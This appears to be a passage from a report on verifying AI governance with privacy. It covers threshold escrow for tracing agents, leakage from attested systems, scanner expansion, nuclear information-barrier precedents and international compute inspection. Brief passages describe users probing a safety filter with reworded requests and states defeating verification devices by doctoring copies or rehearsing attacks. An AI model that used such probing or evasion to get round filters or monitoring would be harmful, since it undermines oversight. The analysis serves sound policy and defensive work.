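Suppose courts in Brazil, France, India, Japan and Kenya each hold a share of the secret tracing key, and decrypting a name takes any three of them. When the research firm's agent rents a machine, it gives the server company the firm's name encrypted with the public tracing key. The encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so the company can't link two orders. The agent also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted name is the one the licensing authority signed, because otherwise the firm could encrypt a made-up name.

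A toy version, using remainders after division by 23, shows how the split works. Let the secret key be 9, and hide it in the formula

f(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x²

The five courts receive f(1) to f(5), which are 15, 2, 16, 11 and 10. Any three values determine the formula and therefore the key. For Brazil, France and India, the calculation is

3×15 − 3×2 + 16 = 55

and 55 leaves a remainder of 9. Brazil and France alone get only as far as 39 plus India's share. Since India's share could be anything from 0 to 22, so could the key, and the two courts have learned nothing about it.

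If the courts rebuilt the key, whoever saw it could open every name in the system. They can avoid this by applying their shares to one encrypted name at a time. The name comes with a number K, and the factor that hides it is K⁹. Brazil returns K¹⁵, France K² and India K¹⁶, which combine as follows:

(K¹⁵)³ × K¹⁶ ÷ (K²)³ = K⁵⁵ = K⁹

The last step works because the exponents in this system also wrap around at 23. The result decrypts one firm's name, and the key stays split among the courts. A real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work out a court's share of the key from its answer. The courts can also generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place.

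Under a threshold design, investigators tracing the hospital attack would have to persuade three courts. If the Indian government ordered its own court to help unmask a journalist's agent, it would get one share and still need two foreign courts. He and colleagues concede that a threshold design resists abuse better than their own. They didn't use one because it would have required rebuilding the national identity service, which already returned reference numbers.

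A 3-of-5 scheme also tolerates the failure of any two holders. If each court independently failed to answer one valid request in ten, at least three would answer 99.1% of the time. If thieves independently had a 5% chance of obtaining each share, their chance of getting at least three would be about 0.12%. These figures don't hold if the holders aren't independent. For example, five agencies of one government could all receive the same order.

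He and colleagues object that states would appoint the holders, so their independence would again depend on institutions. That's true, but it is much harder for one government to order courts in three countries to cooperate than to order two of its own agencies. The bigger problem may be completing legitimate traces. Three legal systems would have to agree that the conduct justified a trace, and investigators might need the name within hours. Losing three shares would make every trace impossible, so the holders would need careful backups, which thieves could target. The mathematics also can't stop three courts from secretly agreeing to a trace.

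Countries may be unable to agree on who holds the shares anyway. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups. Each group could have its own holders, but an agent from one group that did harm in the other might then be untraceable.

### Wallets without escrow

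If the user controls the wallet and there is no escrow, nobody can trace the agent to its owner. The owner can still choose to reveal a name, for example to claim a refund, but after the hospital attack the firm would have a strong reason not to. A system in which nobody can ever trace an agent is what He and colleagues call immunity, and it's hard to disagree when the harm is serious.

A service can partly protect itself by demanding a name before it accepts a risky order, which brings back the files of names, or by demanding a deposit. Ramil and colleagues, whose design uses identifiers that agents and people hold themselves, propose pledging collateral against an agent's actions. A deposit could compensate a victim without revealing the owner, but only up to its value, and one large enough to cover an attack on a hospital would exclude most small firms. Police could also follow payments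 and network records, as they do when a person commits the crime.

An agent's owner may be traceable even without escrow. EU law forbids issuers of wallet credentials from tracking how people use them without the users' permission. But as He and colleagues point out, the wallet's current formats are linkable, so an issuer that obtained a service's records could still identify the user. The issuer could do this without the court order or paperwork that an escrow system might require.

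He and colleagues would choose escrow for owners who worry mainly about companies, and user-controlled wallets for owners who worry mainly about the state. An owner who fears both would find little comfort in escrow if the courts are weak, even though it keeps names from companies.

### The key-escrow debate

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls, and two federal agencies would each hold half of the key needed to decrypt them. As in China's system, both agencies belonged to the same government.

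The computer scientist Hal Abelson and colleagues argued against such access in a 1997 report on key recovery and again in *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015. They argue that stored access gives attackers a valuable target, that it adds complexity that can create new weaknesses, and that governments come to treat it as normal once it exists. Something like the first danger happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

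The original debate was about the contents of messages. Identity escrow stores names, so a single leak reveals less, although a name attached to years of an agent's calls can reveal a great deal. The three designs hold up differently:

| Design | What a thief would need | What wider use would need |
|---|---|---|
| China's two agencies | Both databases | New rules from one government |
| 3-of-5 threshold | Three shares, plus the encrypted names | Consent from three courts for each trace |
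| User-controlled wallet | Each owner's wallet, or a format that allows linking | New rules that make owners show their names |

He and colleagues say that splitting the knowledge between two agencies answers the worry about a single target. The split protects against a thief who breaks into only one agency, but a state intelligence service might well break into both. Because R appears in both databases, one copy of each would be enough to name the owner of every agent. The threshold design protects better against slow theft, since the courts can replace their shares from time to time without changing the key. A thief would then have to steal three shares between one replacement and the next.

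The three designs rank differently on complexity. China's system adds fairly little new cryptography, and He and colleagues claim only a partial answer to the complexity objection. The threshold scheme is the most complicated, with shares to create, replace and recover across five countries. A wallet without escrow needs no tracing machinery.

He and colleagues admit that their architecture cannot prevent a tracing power meant for serious crime from being extended to civil disputes or minor infractions. In China's system, only law and policy prevent this. Three courts could also become more permissive over time, but each would have to agree to do so. With a wallet, a government that wanted names would have to make people disclose them, and those people would notice.

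To make expansion easier to detect, He and colleagues recommend an independent overseer, expiry dates for tracing powers and published totals of traces. They plan to publish at least a rough number of traces for their own system if the government clears it, and they warn that a count of zero might only mean that few people use the system. Commitments could make these totals harder to falsify. Each agency could commit to the legal order's reference number for every disclosure, and an overseer could match the agencies' two lists without seeing R or anyone's name. An order that appeared on only one list would need an explanation, but the overseer would not detect a trace that the government kept off both.

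## What these systems still reveal and who can widen the checks

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the optimistic case, in which the verifier sees only the result of a check. Both sides can also inspect every byte of the code, which nobody can do with a human inspector's memory. This works well for one question and a fixed program. In practice, a regulator may ask many questions, observers can learn from the traffic around those questions, and somebody has the power to change the program.

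### What an observer can still learn

| Tool | What remains visible |
|---|---|
| Attested AI service | When requests arrive, how large they are, and the type of chip and firmware |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | The model's architecture, in most current systems |
| Proof of a training run | The number of layers, the model's rough size and the number of steps |
| Usage licence built into a chip | Which chips need renewal and how heavily the firm uses them |
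| Location check | Roughly where the chip is |
| Network recorder with a sealed room | Whether each sample passed, and which data was suspect if it failed |
| Unlinkable credential | The facts the holder discloses, the time, and usually the issuer |

An observer who knows that somebody sent a long document at 14:03 can look for a matching burst of encrypted traffic. Gloria Z warns that such matches can identify users. Relays that handle many people's requests make matching harder. The machine's operator can't read its encrypted memory but can still see which parts the processor uses.

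Measuring compute in more detail can also reveal more. Some operations run differently depending on the values they process, so a processor's performance counters can reveal secrets, as the CounterSEVeillance attacks showed. It would be safer to let only the attested program read the counters and report a total.

The name of a credential's issuer can reveal something about its holder. If one licensing body serves only hospitals, an agent that shows a credential from that body reveals that it works for a hospital. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes the same problem for browsers, where a token from one website shows that the user has visited that site. A site that could test for tokens from 20 issuers could sort its visitors into about a million groups by which tokens they hold, enough to single out many of them.

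A zero-knowledge proof can hide a credential's issuer by showing only that it is one of those the site accepts. This makes it harder for the site to notice that an issuer is vouching for abusers. The site also can't give a strict issuer's users more access at the start, because that would reveal their issuer, so everyone starts with the access suited to the least strict issuer. Mozilla proposes that users attach an encrypted record of their issuer. Several servers would jointly add up these records and give the site a score for each issuer, without revealing which one any person used.

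### Narrowing down a secret with yes-or-no questions

A perfect proof still reveals its answer, and enough answers can reveal the secret. Take the firm that used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and suppose the regulator knows only that the total is a whole number of units between 1 and 100, where one unit is 10^23 FLOP. The regulator may choose a threshold, and the firm proves whether its total is above it:

| Is the total above… | Answer | Totals still possible |
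|---|---|---|
| 50? | Yes | 51 to 100 |
| 75? | Yes | 76 to 100 |
| 88? | Yes | 89 to 100 |
| 94? | No | 89 to 94 |
| 91? | No | 89 to 91 |
| 90? | No | 89 or 90 |
| 89? | Yes | 90 |

The regulator has learned the exact figure from seven proofs, even though each proof revealed only its answer. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one value out of a million. The firm can avoid this if its licence sets a single threshold before the run starts.

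The number of answers also limits how much information can leak. A million yes-or-no answers can reveal at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. So such questions threaten short secrets, such as a compute total or whether a document was in the training data, much more than they threaten the weights.

When the regulator must keep its test questions secret, the firm can't judge how much an answer reveals. The two sides can still agree on the number of questions and the permitted answers.

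Users can probe a safety filter in the same way, by sending it many variations of a request and noting which ones it blocks. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, write that the only real defence against extracting a model's secrets is to run it on a trusted server, watch the queries and cut off anyone who seems to be probing it. But recognising a probe may require linking a person's requests to each other, which an anonymous service is meant to prevent.

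### A million false alarms a day

Suppose an attested filter scans a billion chats a day and one chat in a million is harmful. The filter catches 99% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- Harmful chats: 1,000, of which it flags 990
- Harmless chats: 999,999,000, of which it flags 999,999

The filter flags about a million chats, of which roughly one in a thousand is harmful. For half of the flagged chats to be harmful, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless chat in a million, a thousandth of its current rate.

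The filter itself can run without anyone reading a word, so the privacy of the whole system depends on what happens to the flagged chats:

| What happens to a flagged chat | Result each day |
|---|---|
| The program refuses to answer and keeps no record | About a million wrong refusals, but nobody reads a chat |
| A second private filter checks it, and staff read what remains | About 2,000 chats read, half of them harmless, if the two filters make unrelated mistakes |
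| Staff read every flagged chat | About a million harmless chats read |
| The program reports it to the police | About a million false reports |

Refusing without keeping a record is the most private option, but someone with a harmful request can reword it and try again. Passing flagged chats to a second private system, as Gloria Z suggests, would probably help less than it seems to, because two filters trained on similar examples will tend to make similar mistakes. If the second filter repeated only a tenth of the first one's mistakes, about 100,000 harmless chats a day would still reach the staff.

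Cost alone won't stop a company from having people read a million innocent conversations a day. At one minute each, that would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, and Abelson and colleagues report that Facebook already had 15,000 moderators.

Another option is to act only after several flags. Someone who has 1,000 chats a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, but practically no chance of 30 if the errors are random. They may not be, since a crime novelist would be flagged much more often than most people. Abelson and colleagues also expect more errors in minority languages, for which developers have fewer harmless examples. A threshold of 30 would miss someone who asks a single dangerous question, and the service would have to keep a count for every user.

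### Who decides what the filter looks for

Attestation can prove that a particular filter ran, but somebody has to decide which filter is allowed. If a government wants a weapons filter to look for political organising as well, the company changes the program, the auditor approves its new hash, and every attestation check succeeds as before. A licensing authority can likewise add a condition the next time it renews a chip's allowance, and a firm that refuses may have only days of computing left.

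Apple's plan to scan photos is the best-documented case of this problem. In August 2021, Apple proposed that its phones compare photos bound for iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse. The phones would use a perceptual hash, which, unlike SHA-256, stays the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. To protect privacy, Apple designed the system so that the phone couldn't tell whether a photo matched, and Apple's server could detect matches only after about 30 of them. Apple would then see low-resolution copies, run a second hash and have an employee check the images before reporting anyone. An image could go on the list of known images only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it.

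Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers, praised Apple for publishing the design but concluded that it was unsafe. Apple could lower the threshold of 30 or drop the two-jurisdiction rule, and governments could press it to do either. Two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could also satisfy that rule by submitting the same list. Extending the search from photos to text would take only a software update. The cryptography would have protected photos that weren't on the list, but it didn't restrict what could be added to the list.

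The researchers also argued that cost partly limits searches. The average wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 in 2020, while one more search by a scanner already on every phone is almost free.

The ACLU (2021), an American civil-liberties group, published a letter in which organisations from around the world urged Apple to abandon the plan. Apple delayed it and, according to the child-safety group Heat Initiative, dropped it in December 2022. In a letter to that group, Apple (2023) asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Heat Initiative raised the serious objection that the plan would have removed millions of abuse images, which also violate the privacy of the children in them.

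Apple never launched its scanner, so nobody knows whether governments would have managed to widen what it searched for. One precedent is Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. It was advertised as a pornography filter but also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam shows what a government can do with a scanner it controls, but it doesn't show that every company would give in to government demands.

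Abelson and colleagues treat any system meant to be a private space like a user's own device, wherever its computers are. By that standard, their criticism also applies to filters in confidential AI services, even though users knowingly send their chats to a server instead of keeping them on a phone.

### When only approved software may connect

Attestation can also shut people out without revealing anything about them. In 2023, Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites ask for a signed statement about a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Google's *Intent to Prototype* described it as a way to fight abuse while protecting privacy.

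Most objections were about control. The company signing the statements would decide which systems to approve, and each website would decide which of those to accept. *WEI?*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predicted that some sites would block everyone without an approved browser and operating system. New browsers would then struggle to find users.

Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* compares this with the American telephone network before 1968, when customers could connect only the phone company's equipment. After regulators lifted the ban, people connected answering machines, fax machines and eventually modems. The article acknowledges that the phone company's concerns had some basis, because outsiders did exploit the open network to make free calls. Approval rules can prevent some abuse, but they also prevent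 some inventions, and it's hard to know how many.

In November 2023, Google (2023) announced that it was no longer considering the proposal and would test a narrower check for media players inside Android apps. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, still use the same idea. They hide the user's identity from websites but depend on attested Apple hardware. Mozilla fears that if such tokens spread, people would need expensive devices from a few manufacturers to use the web.

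The Internet Architecture Board (2023), which advises on internet standards, considers attestation useful for services that deliberately restrict access but inappropriate for open ones. It warns that compulsory attestation would hamper audits and security research. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, asked the board to recognise attestation's many good uses and not to equate it with Google's proposal. Both positions are compatible with using attestation in a data centre with thousands of GPUs, where access is already restricted, but the case for requiring it from every agent that opens a web page is much weaker.

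Even in data centres, a rule that only approved programs may run would stop a researcher from trying a new training method until somebody had reviewed the code. Regulators could avoid most of this harm by applying the rule only to runs above a compute threshold, though lowering the threshold later would bring the problem back.

Mozilla proposes limiting how much a visitor can do on the open web, whatever software they use. A company that already knows the visitor, such as a VPN provider, vouches for them anonymously. The website exchanges this voucher for a credential with a hidden balance, as in Anonymous Credit Tokens, and raises or lowers the balance based on the visitor's behaviour. Agents can use their owner's credential, or the company that runs them can vouch for them. The design is still a sketch without a full security analysis. But South warns that without reliable ways to authenticate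 agents, the open web could end up locked down.

### Testing the safeguards

Public logs of every program version work best against secret changes. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a chat app that drug dealers used, by sending out a doctored version through its update server. If the phones had accepted only publicly logged versions, the police would have had to publish theirs. A log doesn't stop a government from widening a filter openly, and it protects users only if somebody checks each new version.

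Those examiners can check the program against its rules if the rules are published. But the examples used by a filter for weapons instructions can't all be published, just as Apple couldn't publish abuse images. Even someone allowed to see the material could miss a hidden target. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an abuse image so that its perceptual hash also matches a photo of the Tiananmen protests. An inspector would see only a genuine abuse image on the list. Inspectors should also test the filter on lawful political and religious material and publish how often it flags that material.

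Limits on queries are easy to enforce if the attested program counts them. But the limit has to apply to the combined queries of everyone who may ask. In the earlier example, two agencies with four questions each could work out the firm's total by sharing their answers.

Requiring several independent bodies to agree makes it harder to add a target to a list. For credentials, by contrast, approval from any one of several issuers should be enough, so that no single issuer can exclude people. But adding issuers also gives abusers more chances to find a careless one. In both cases, the bodies must be independent of each other, so two agencies of the same government would not qualify.

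Expiry dates can limit checks or help them grow, depending on what expires. If the legal power to scan ends after two years, the government has to justify it again, although that may be easy after an attack. If a firm's permission to use its chips ends every three months, the authority can add conditions at each renewal, four times a year. Powers to check should therefore expire automatically, while the conditions of a licence should stay fixed for its full term.

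Attestation can also restrict the authorities, as Gloria Z suggests. For example, the first filter could encrypt flagged chats so that only an attested program at the agency could open them. That program could delete false alarms, cap the number of chats it passes to officials, and publish the total. This would be a strong safeguard against quiet expansion, because a program with a higher cap would have a different hash and couldn't open the chats until someone approved it. Attestation wouldn't control what officials do with the chats they receive, or reveal a second surveillance system that the government hadn't declared.

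## Whether states would accept verification they cannot inspect

A government can order a company to put a recorder in its data centre, but it can't order a rival government to do so. The two states would have to agree on the equipment, and each has reason to suspect a device it didn't build or can't take apart. Nuclear arms control faced this problem decades ago, and several projects tried to build devices that both sides could trust.

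### One device, two kinds of trust

Suppose a country says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets about the weapon. The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed box in which a computer analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe two tests that such a box has to pass. Authentication gives the inspector (the verifier) confidence that the light correctly shows what is in the container, and certification gives the host (the prover) confidence that the box reveals nothing else.

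Each side tends to distrust a verification device that the other supplies. The host has to worry that the inspector's device hides a memory chip or transmitter, while the inspector has to worry that the host's device will show a green light whatever the container holds. Letting the other side examine the device doesn't solve the problem. Both sides want to be the last to examine it in private, because whoever does so could also alter it.

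Under the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly disassembling it while an inspector watched, and kept it in its own building between uses. This arrangement was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons. A device that analysed a warhead's composition would need far more electronics, which would create far more places to hide something.

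MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence, while the inspector accepts "appropriate" confidence. This seems to give the host more bargaining power, but most treaties are reciprocal, so today's host is the inspector on the next visit, and either side can veto the design. MacArthur and colleagues also propose that neither side may add a part that the other doesn't fully understand. An advanced AI chip breaks this rule because almost no one except its maker fully understands it.

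A data centre raises the same two worries. A recorder that the United States built and installed in China might copy a model's weights, and one that China built might record false traffic. American and Chinese arms-control scientists have discussed the nuclear version of this problem. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, slides for a joint meeting in Beijing, Marleau (2015) stressed that both tests apply to the whole system, not only to its hardware. For AI, the whole system would include the software that chooses samples and the people who guard the machines.

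### A finished system that nobody used

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted to place plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring without showing inspectors anything classified. *The Trilateral Initiative* is an account by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout.

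The three parties considered four levels of ambition. The least ambitious covered only unclassified material, and the most ambitious followed each warhead from the moment it came off its missile. They chose the second level, at which the IAEA would monitor classified objects without trying to establish that they came from warheads. Going further would have meant giving the IAEA a reference measurement of a real warhead, which raised much greater security concerns.

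They then looked for an instrument that could measure freely but couldn't extract a secret, and found none. So they put ordinary instruments behind information barriers and reduced the results to three yes-or-no questions. Does the object contain plutonium? Does it have at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does? Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum? An object with a ratio of 15 and one with a ratio of 30 would both pass the second question, and the inspector couldn't tell them apart.

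The parties also had to decide how much cheating mattered. They used a working figure of 1% of the monitored stock, which they thought could be enough to signal a strategic change, and based their sample sizes on it. An AI treaty would need a similar threshold, since even 1% of a large fleet could be enough for a secret training run.

In 2002 the joint working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. The parties had essentially agreed on arrangements for one storage site in each country. But the new Bush administration didn't support the wider disarmament agenda that included the project, the Putin government was less keen than its predecessor, and a separate plutonium agreement had taken up much of the political attention. The two governments declared the initiative a success and left it to each state to negotiate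 an agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

The working group was judging its own work, and routine inspections might have exposed problems it missed. Still, its history suggests that governments may not adopt a verification system even after engineers have made it work.

### Norwegian inspectors at a British weapons site

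In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to design an information barrier together. They tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). These early versions measured substitutes for plutonium.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the finished box, which ran on batteries, used standard commercial parts and checked whether the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold. In 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present, and then changed it to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested the improved method on standard samples with known ratios. The method could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret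 a result from an unknown object in the field.

The two countries also rehearsed inspections, and these went less smoothly. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a facility at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. They represented a fictional country called Luvania, and their hosts represented a nuclear power called Torland. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They gave the inspectors no building plans and wouldn't say how the warhead containers were made.

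The inspectors left without fully understanding the site. Without the plans, they couldn't identify routes by which the host might divert material. They also lacked details of the container, so they couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or how well the detector would work. Because they knew too little about the room where the detector would stand, they suspected that the host could fool it. Fire and explosives rules also cut into their time and limited how they could talk to each other.

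Improving the information barrier would not have fixed this, because the missing evidence concerned everything around the barrier. An inspector of AI compute who received a correct result from a sealed computer would have the same difficulty if the host refused to explain where the cables in the next room went. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties need detailed procedures before a visit and probably several visits before an inspection. They also suggested that a host ask why each fact is classified, since it could safely share some secrets with the inspector that it shouldn't make public.

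The United States and the United Kingdom, two friendly governments, ran their own verification exercise in 2010 and 2011, with no real warhead at stake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* says the exercise showed how easily something could disrupt the participants' confidence in the process.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

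In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid collecting the secret measurement, by adapting the zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. Philippe and Glaser (2014) explain the problem this was meant to solve. An honest host struggles to prove that a warhead is real without showing classified data, and an inspector who sees neither the data nor the equipment that processes it struggles to rule out a trick.

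The inspector starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile on duty. The host then presents another object and says it is the same kind of warhead. A machine fires neutrons through both, and detectors behind each count the neutrons that get through.

The counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with some counts beforehand. Suppose 640 neutrons reach one detector behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads that detector with 360, which brings the total to 1,000. It does the same for every other detector, so a genuine warhead produces 1,000 everywhere and the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake lets only 400 neutrons through at that point, the total is 760. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so a shortfall of 240 is very unlikely to be chance. (The preloaded counts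 have to vary randomly too, or the amount of variation would hint at how many of the 1,000 were real.)

A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random, immediately before the test, which set goes with which warhead, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* explains. The doctored set then has a 50% chance of ending up behind the fake. Over ten tests, the host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection every time.

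In 2016 a Princeton team tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and it distinguished matching arrangements from altered ones. The experiment didn't use a warhead or nuclear material. According to R&D World, a later method called CONFIDANTE removes the preloading step and lets the inspector take the measurement in real time. No treaty has used either method.

The Princeton detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they contained no computer that anyone could tamper with. Nuclear researchers have also suggested storing secret reference data on punched cards, because both sides can understand a punched card completely. AI verification can't avoid electronics, because an AI model is data, and checking it means copying, hashing or running that data on a computer.

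### What China and the United States have said about chips

The best-documented dispute over trust in AI chips began on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20. NVIDIA had designed this chip for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and told NVIDIA to explain the risks and supply documents. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

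NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that nobody should add backdoors or kill switches, because attackers would find and exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. But he accepted optional software that a chip's owner controls, and NVIDIA took this approach with the location software it announced that December.

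American officials had given China some reason for suspicion, though not about the H20 itself. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in August that officials were discussing software or hardware changes that would make chips easier to locate. These statements concern export controls, in which one country checks on another without offering anything comparable in return.

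On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement a day later. The next exchange was due by November. A channel for incidents lets each government warn the other or explain an accident, but it doesn't by itself give either one the right to enter the other's data centres or attach equipment there.

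We can fairly safely infer from the H20 dispute that China would reject a licensing block or location check that an American company built into a chip under American law. The dispute is much weaker evidence of how China would treat equipment that its own engineers had helped to design, and it doesn't show whether the United States would let Chinese engineers near its largest data centres.

The dispute was hard to settle with evidence because NVIDIA would have had to prove that something doesn't exist. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why even a rich state can't check this for itself. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. A laboratory could try to photograph and grind away each layer in turn, but that destroys the chip. Nobody knows how to prove that the next chip from the same factory is identical,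 so clean results from 50 chips don't guarantee that the 51st is clean.

The alternative is to watch the factory make the chips. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance, because an inspector could learn design and manufacturing trade secrets that governments regard as matters of national security. They note that simpler chips from older production lines are easier to inspect or build jointly but would be far slower. Most proposals therefore try to avoid trusting the AI chip at all.

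### Oxford's two routes to a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to approximate what they call verifiable confidential computing. Ideally, nobody else could see what a state had computed, but the state could later prove exactly what it had done and that it had done nothing else.

Both routes start in the prover's own data centre, where equipment produces commitments to the code, data and results of each job. In one route, the AI chips produce these commitments using their confidential-computing features. In the other, new network hardware hashes the traffic between groups of machines, much as in Cankaya's design. The verifier receives the commitments but none of the data.

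The checking happens in a second data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor, preferably in a neutral country. The prover sends encrypted data there, and the verifier supplies its secret tests. The computers confirm that the data matches the earlier commitments, run the tests, release the results and delete the data. As in OpenMined's trial, the prover never sees the tests, so a test could be a disguised attempt to extract its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides use further tests to check the tests.

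Much of the hardware for the chip route already exists, but a rival state would have to accept the vendor's root of trust, and Harack and colleagues concede that a capable state might well find flaws in the chips' protections. The network route does not depend on that root of trust, but it needs hardware that nobody has deployed at scale. Harack and colleagues would like to run both at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

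A neutral data centre would also be a tempting target for theft, because it would handle the most valuable models of several countries. Scher and Thiergart's worry about current chips therefore applies even more strongly here. Harack and colleagues propose encrypting everything that leaves the building with keys from both sides, so that neither could read a stolen file alone. But they also say that no civilian AI data centre is believed able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. Cankaya's sealed room stays inside the prover's own site, which should make the prover more comfortable and the verifier less so.

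Harack and colleagues think a state couldn't verify detailed rules on another's data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chip might take only several months to build. Even once built, their scheme couldn't fully check a job that uses outside tools such as the internet, because information can enter and leave with each request. AI agents use such tools, so a treaty on agents would be harder to verify than one on training.

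### Building a device together and taking copies apart

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets both sides trust a device without either getting the last private look:

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host builds or obtains several identical copies and certifies them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection, and one or more others to take home.
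4. The inspector's laboratory tests the copies it took home in any way it likes, including taking them apart.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the site and then use it. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

The host is safe because it certified every copy of the measuring device, and the copies that leave the country have never measured anything secret. The inspector is safer because the host doesn't know where each copy will go.

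Suppose there are ten copies of an inspection device, and the inspector uses one and takes two others home to a laboratory. A host that wants to cheat does best by doctoring three. The inspector then has a 30% chance of using a doctored copy. If that happens, there is a 58% chance that both copies in the laboratory are clean, so the cheating succeeds 17.5% of the time. The laboratory receives at least one doctored copy 53% of the time. Taking more copies home improves the inspector's odds, but it requires building more devices and guarding all of them between the choice and the inspection. MacArthur and colleagues admit that people often invoke random selection without understanding the practicalities.

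The calculation assumes that the laboratory can recognise a doctored copy. That is plausible for a fibre splitter or a simple recorder, but not for a leading AI chip. Joint design has the same limit. A foreign government could rely on an open chip design only if someone could scan the finished chip's layout and check that it matches the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

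Another approach is to have each side supply part of the device. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side receives the result on its own separate unit. An inspector trying to steal secrets would have to get them out through hardware that the host built, and a host trying to falsify a result would have to do so without controlling the program. Both are possible, but harder than tampering with a device that one side built alone.

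Cankaya's system takes this division furthest, since it needs no chip that both sides trust. Cankaya would make the shared optical parts easy to replace, so that either side could send one to a laboratory at very short notice. Cankaya aims to fit the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

Cankaya also asks for less than perfect security. A state that has signed a treaty wants to keep its cheating secret, so one detection spoils everything. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

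chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose five times as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, a detection rate above 20% is enough to deter it. If it would lose only slightly more than it hopes to gain, the rate has to be close to 100%. A government that thinks a secret AI programme would give it a decisive advantage may believe it is in the second situation. It can also test an attack on a copy of the verification system in its own laboratory and use the attack only once it works reliably.

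None of these designs would reveal a hidden data centre, which is one reason to add checks that don't depend on equipment.

### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check. They argue that each could eventually verify an agreement by itself and that using several would cover for the failure of any one:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Closest view of what a chip does | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
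| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with partial re-running of jobs | Can work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
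| National intelligence | May not need the other state's cooperation | Hard for third countries to verify |

The human layers could start first, but nobody knows how effective they would be. The technical layers will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues based these judgements on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and published them in a working paper before formal peer review.

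The value of several layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If they were fully independent, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. If the three technical layers shared a flaw that made them succeed or fail together, the figure would drop to 76%. A state could create such a flaw by sabotaging a component that all three use. It could also weaken all the human layers at once by employing only people it trusts completely.

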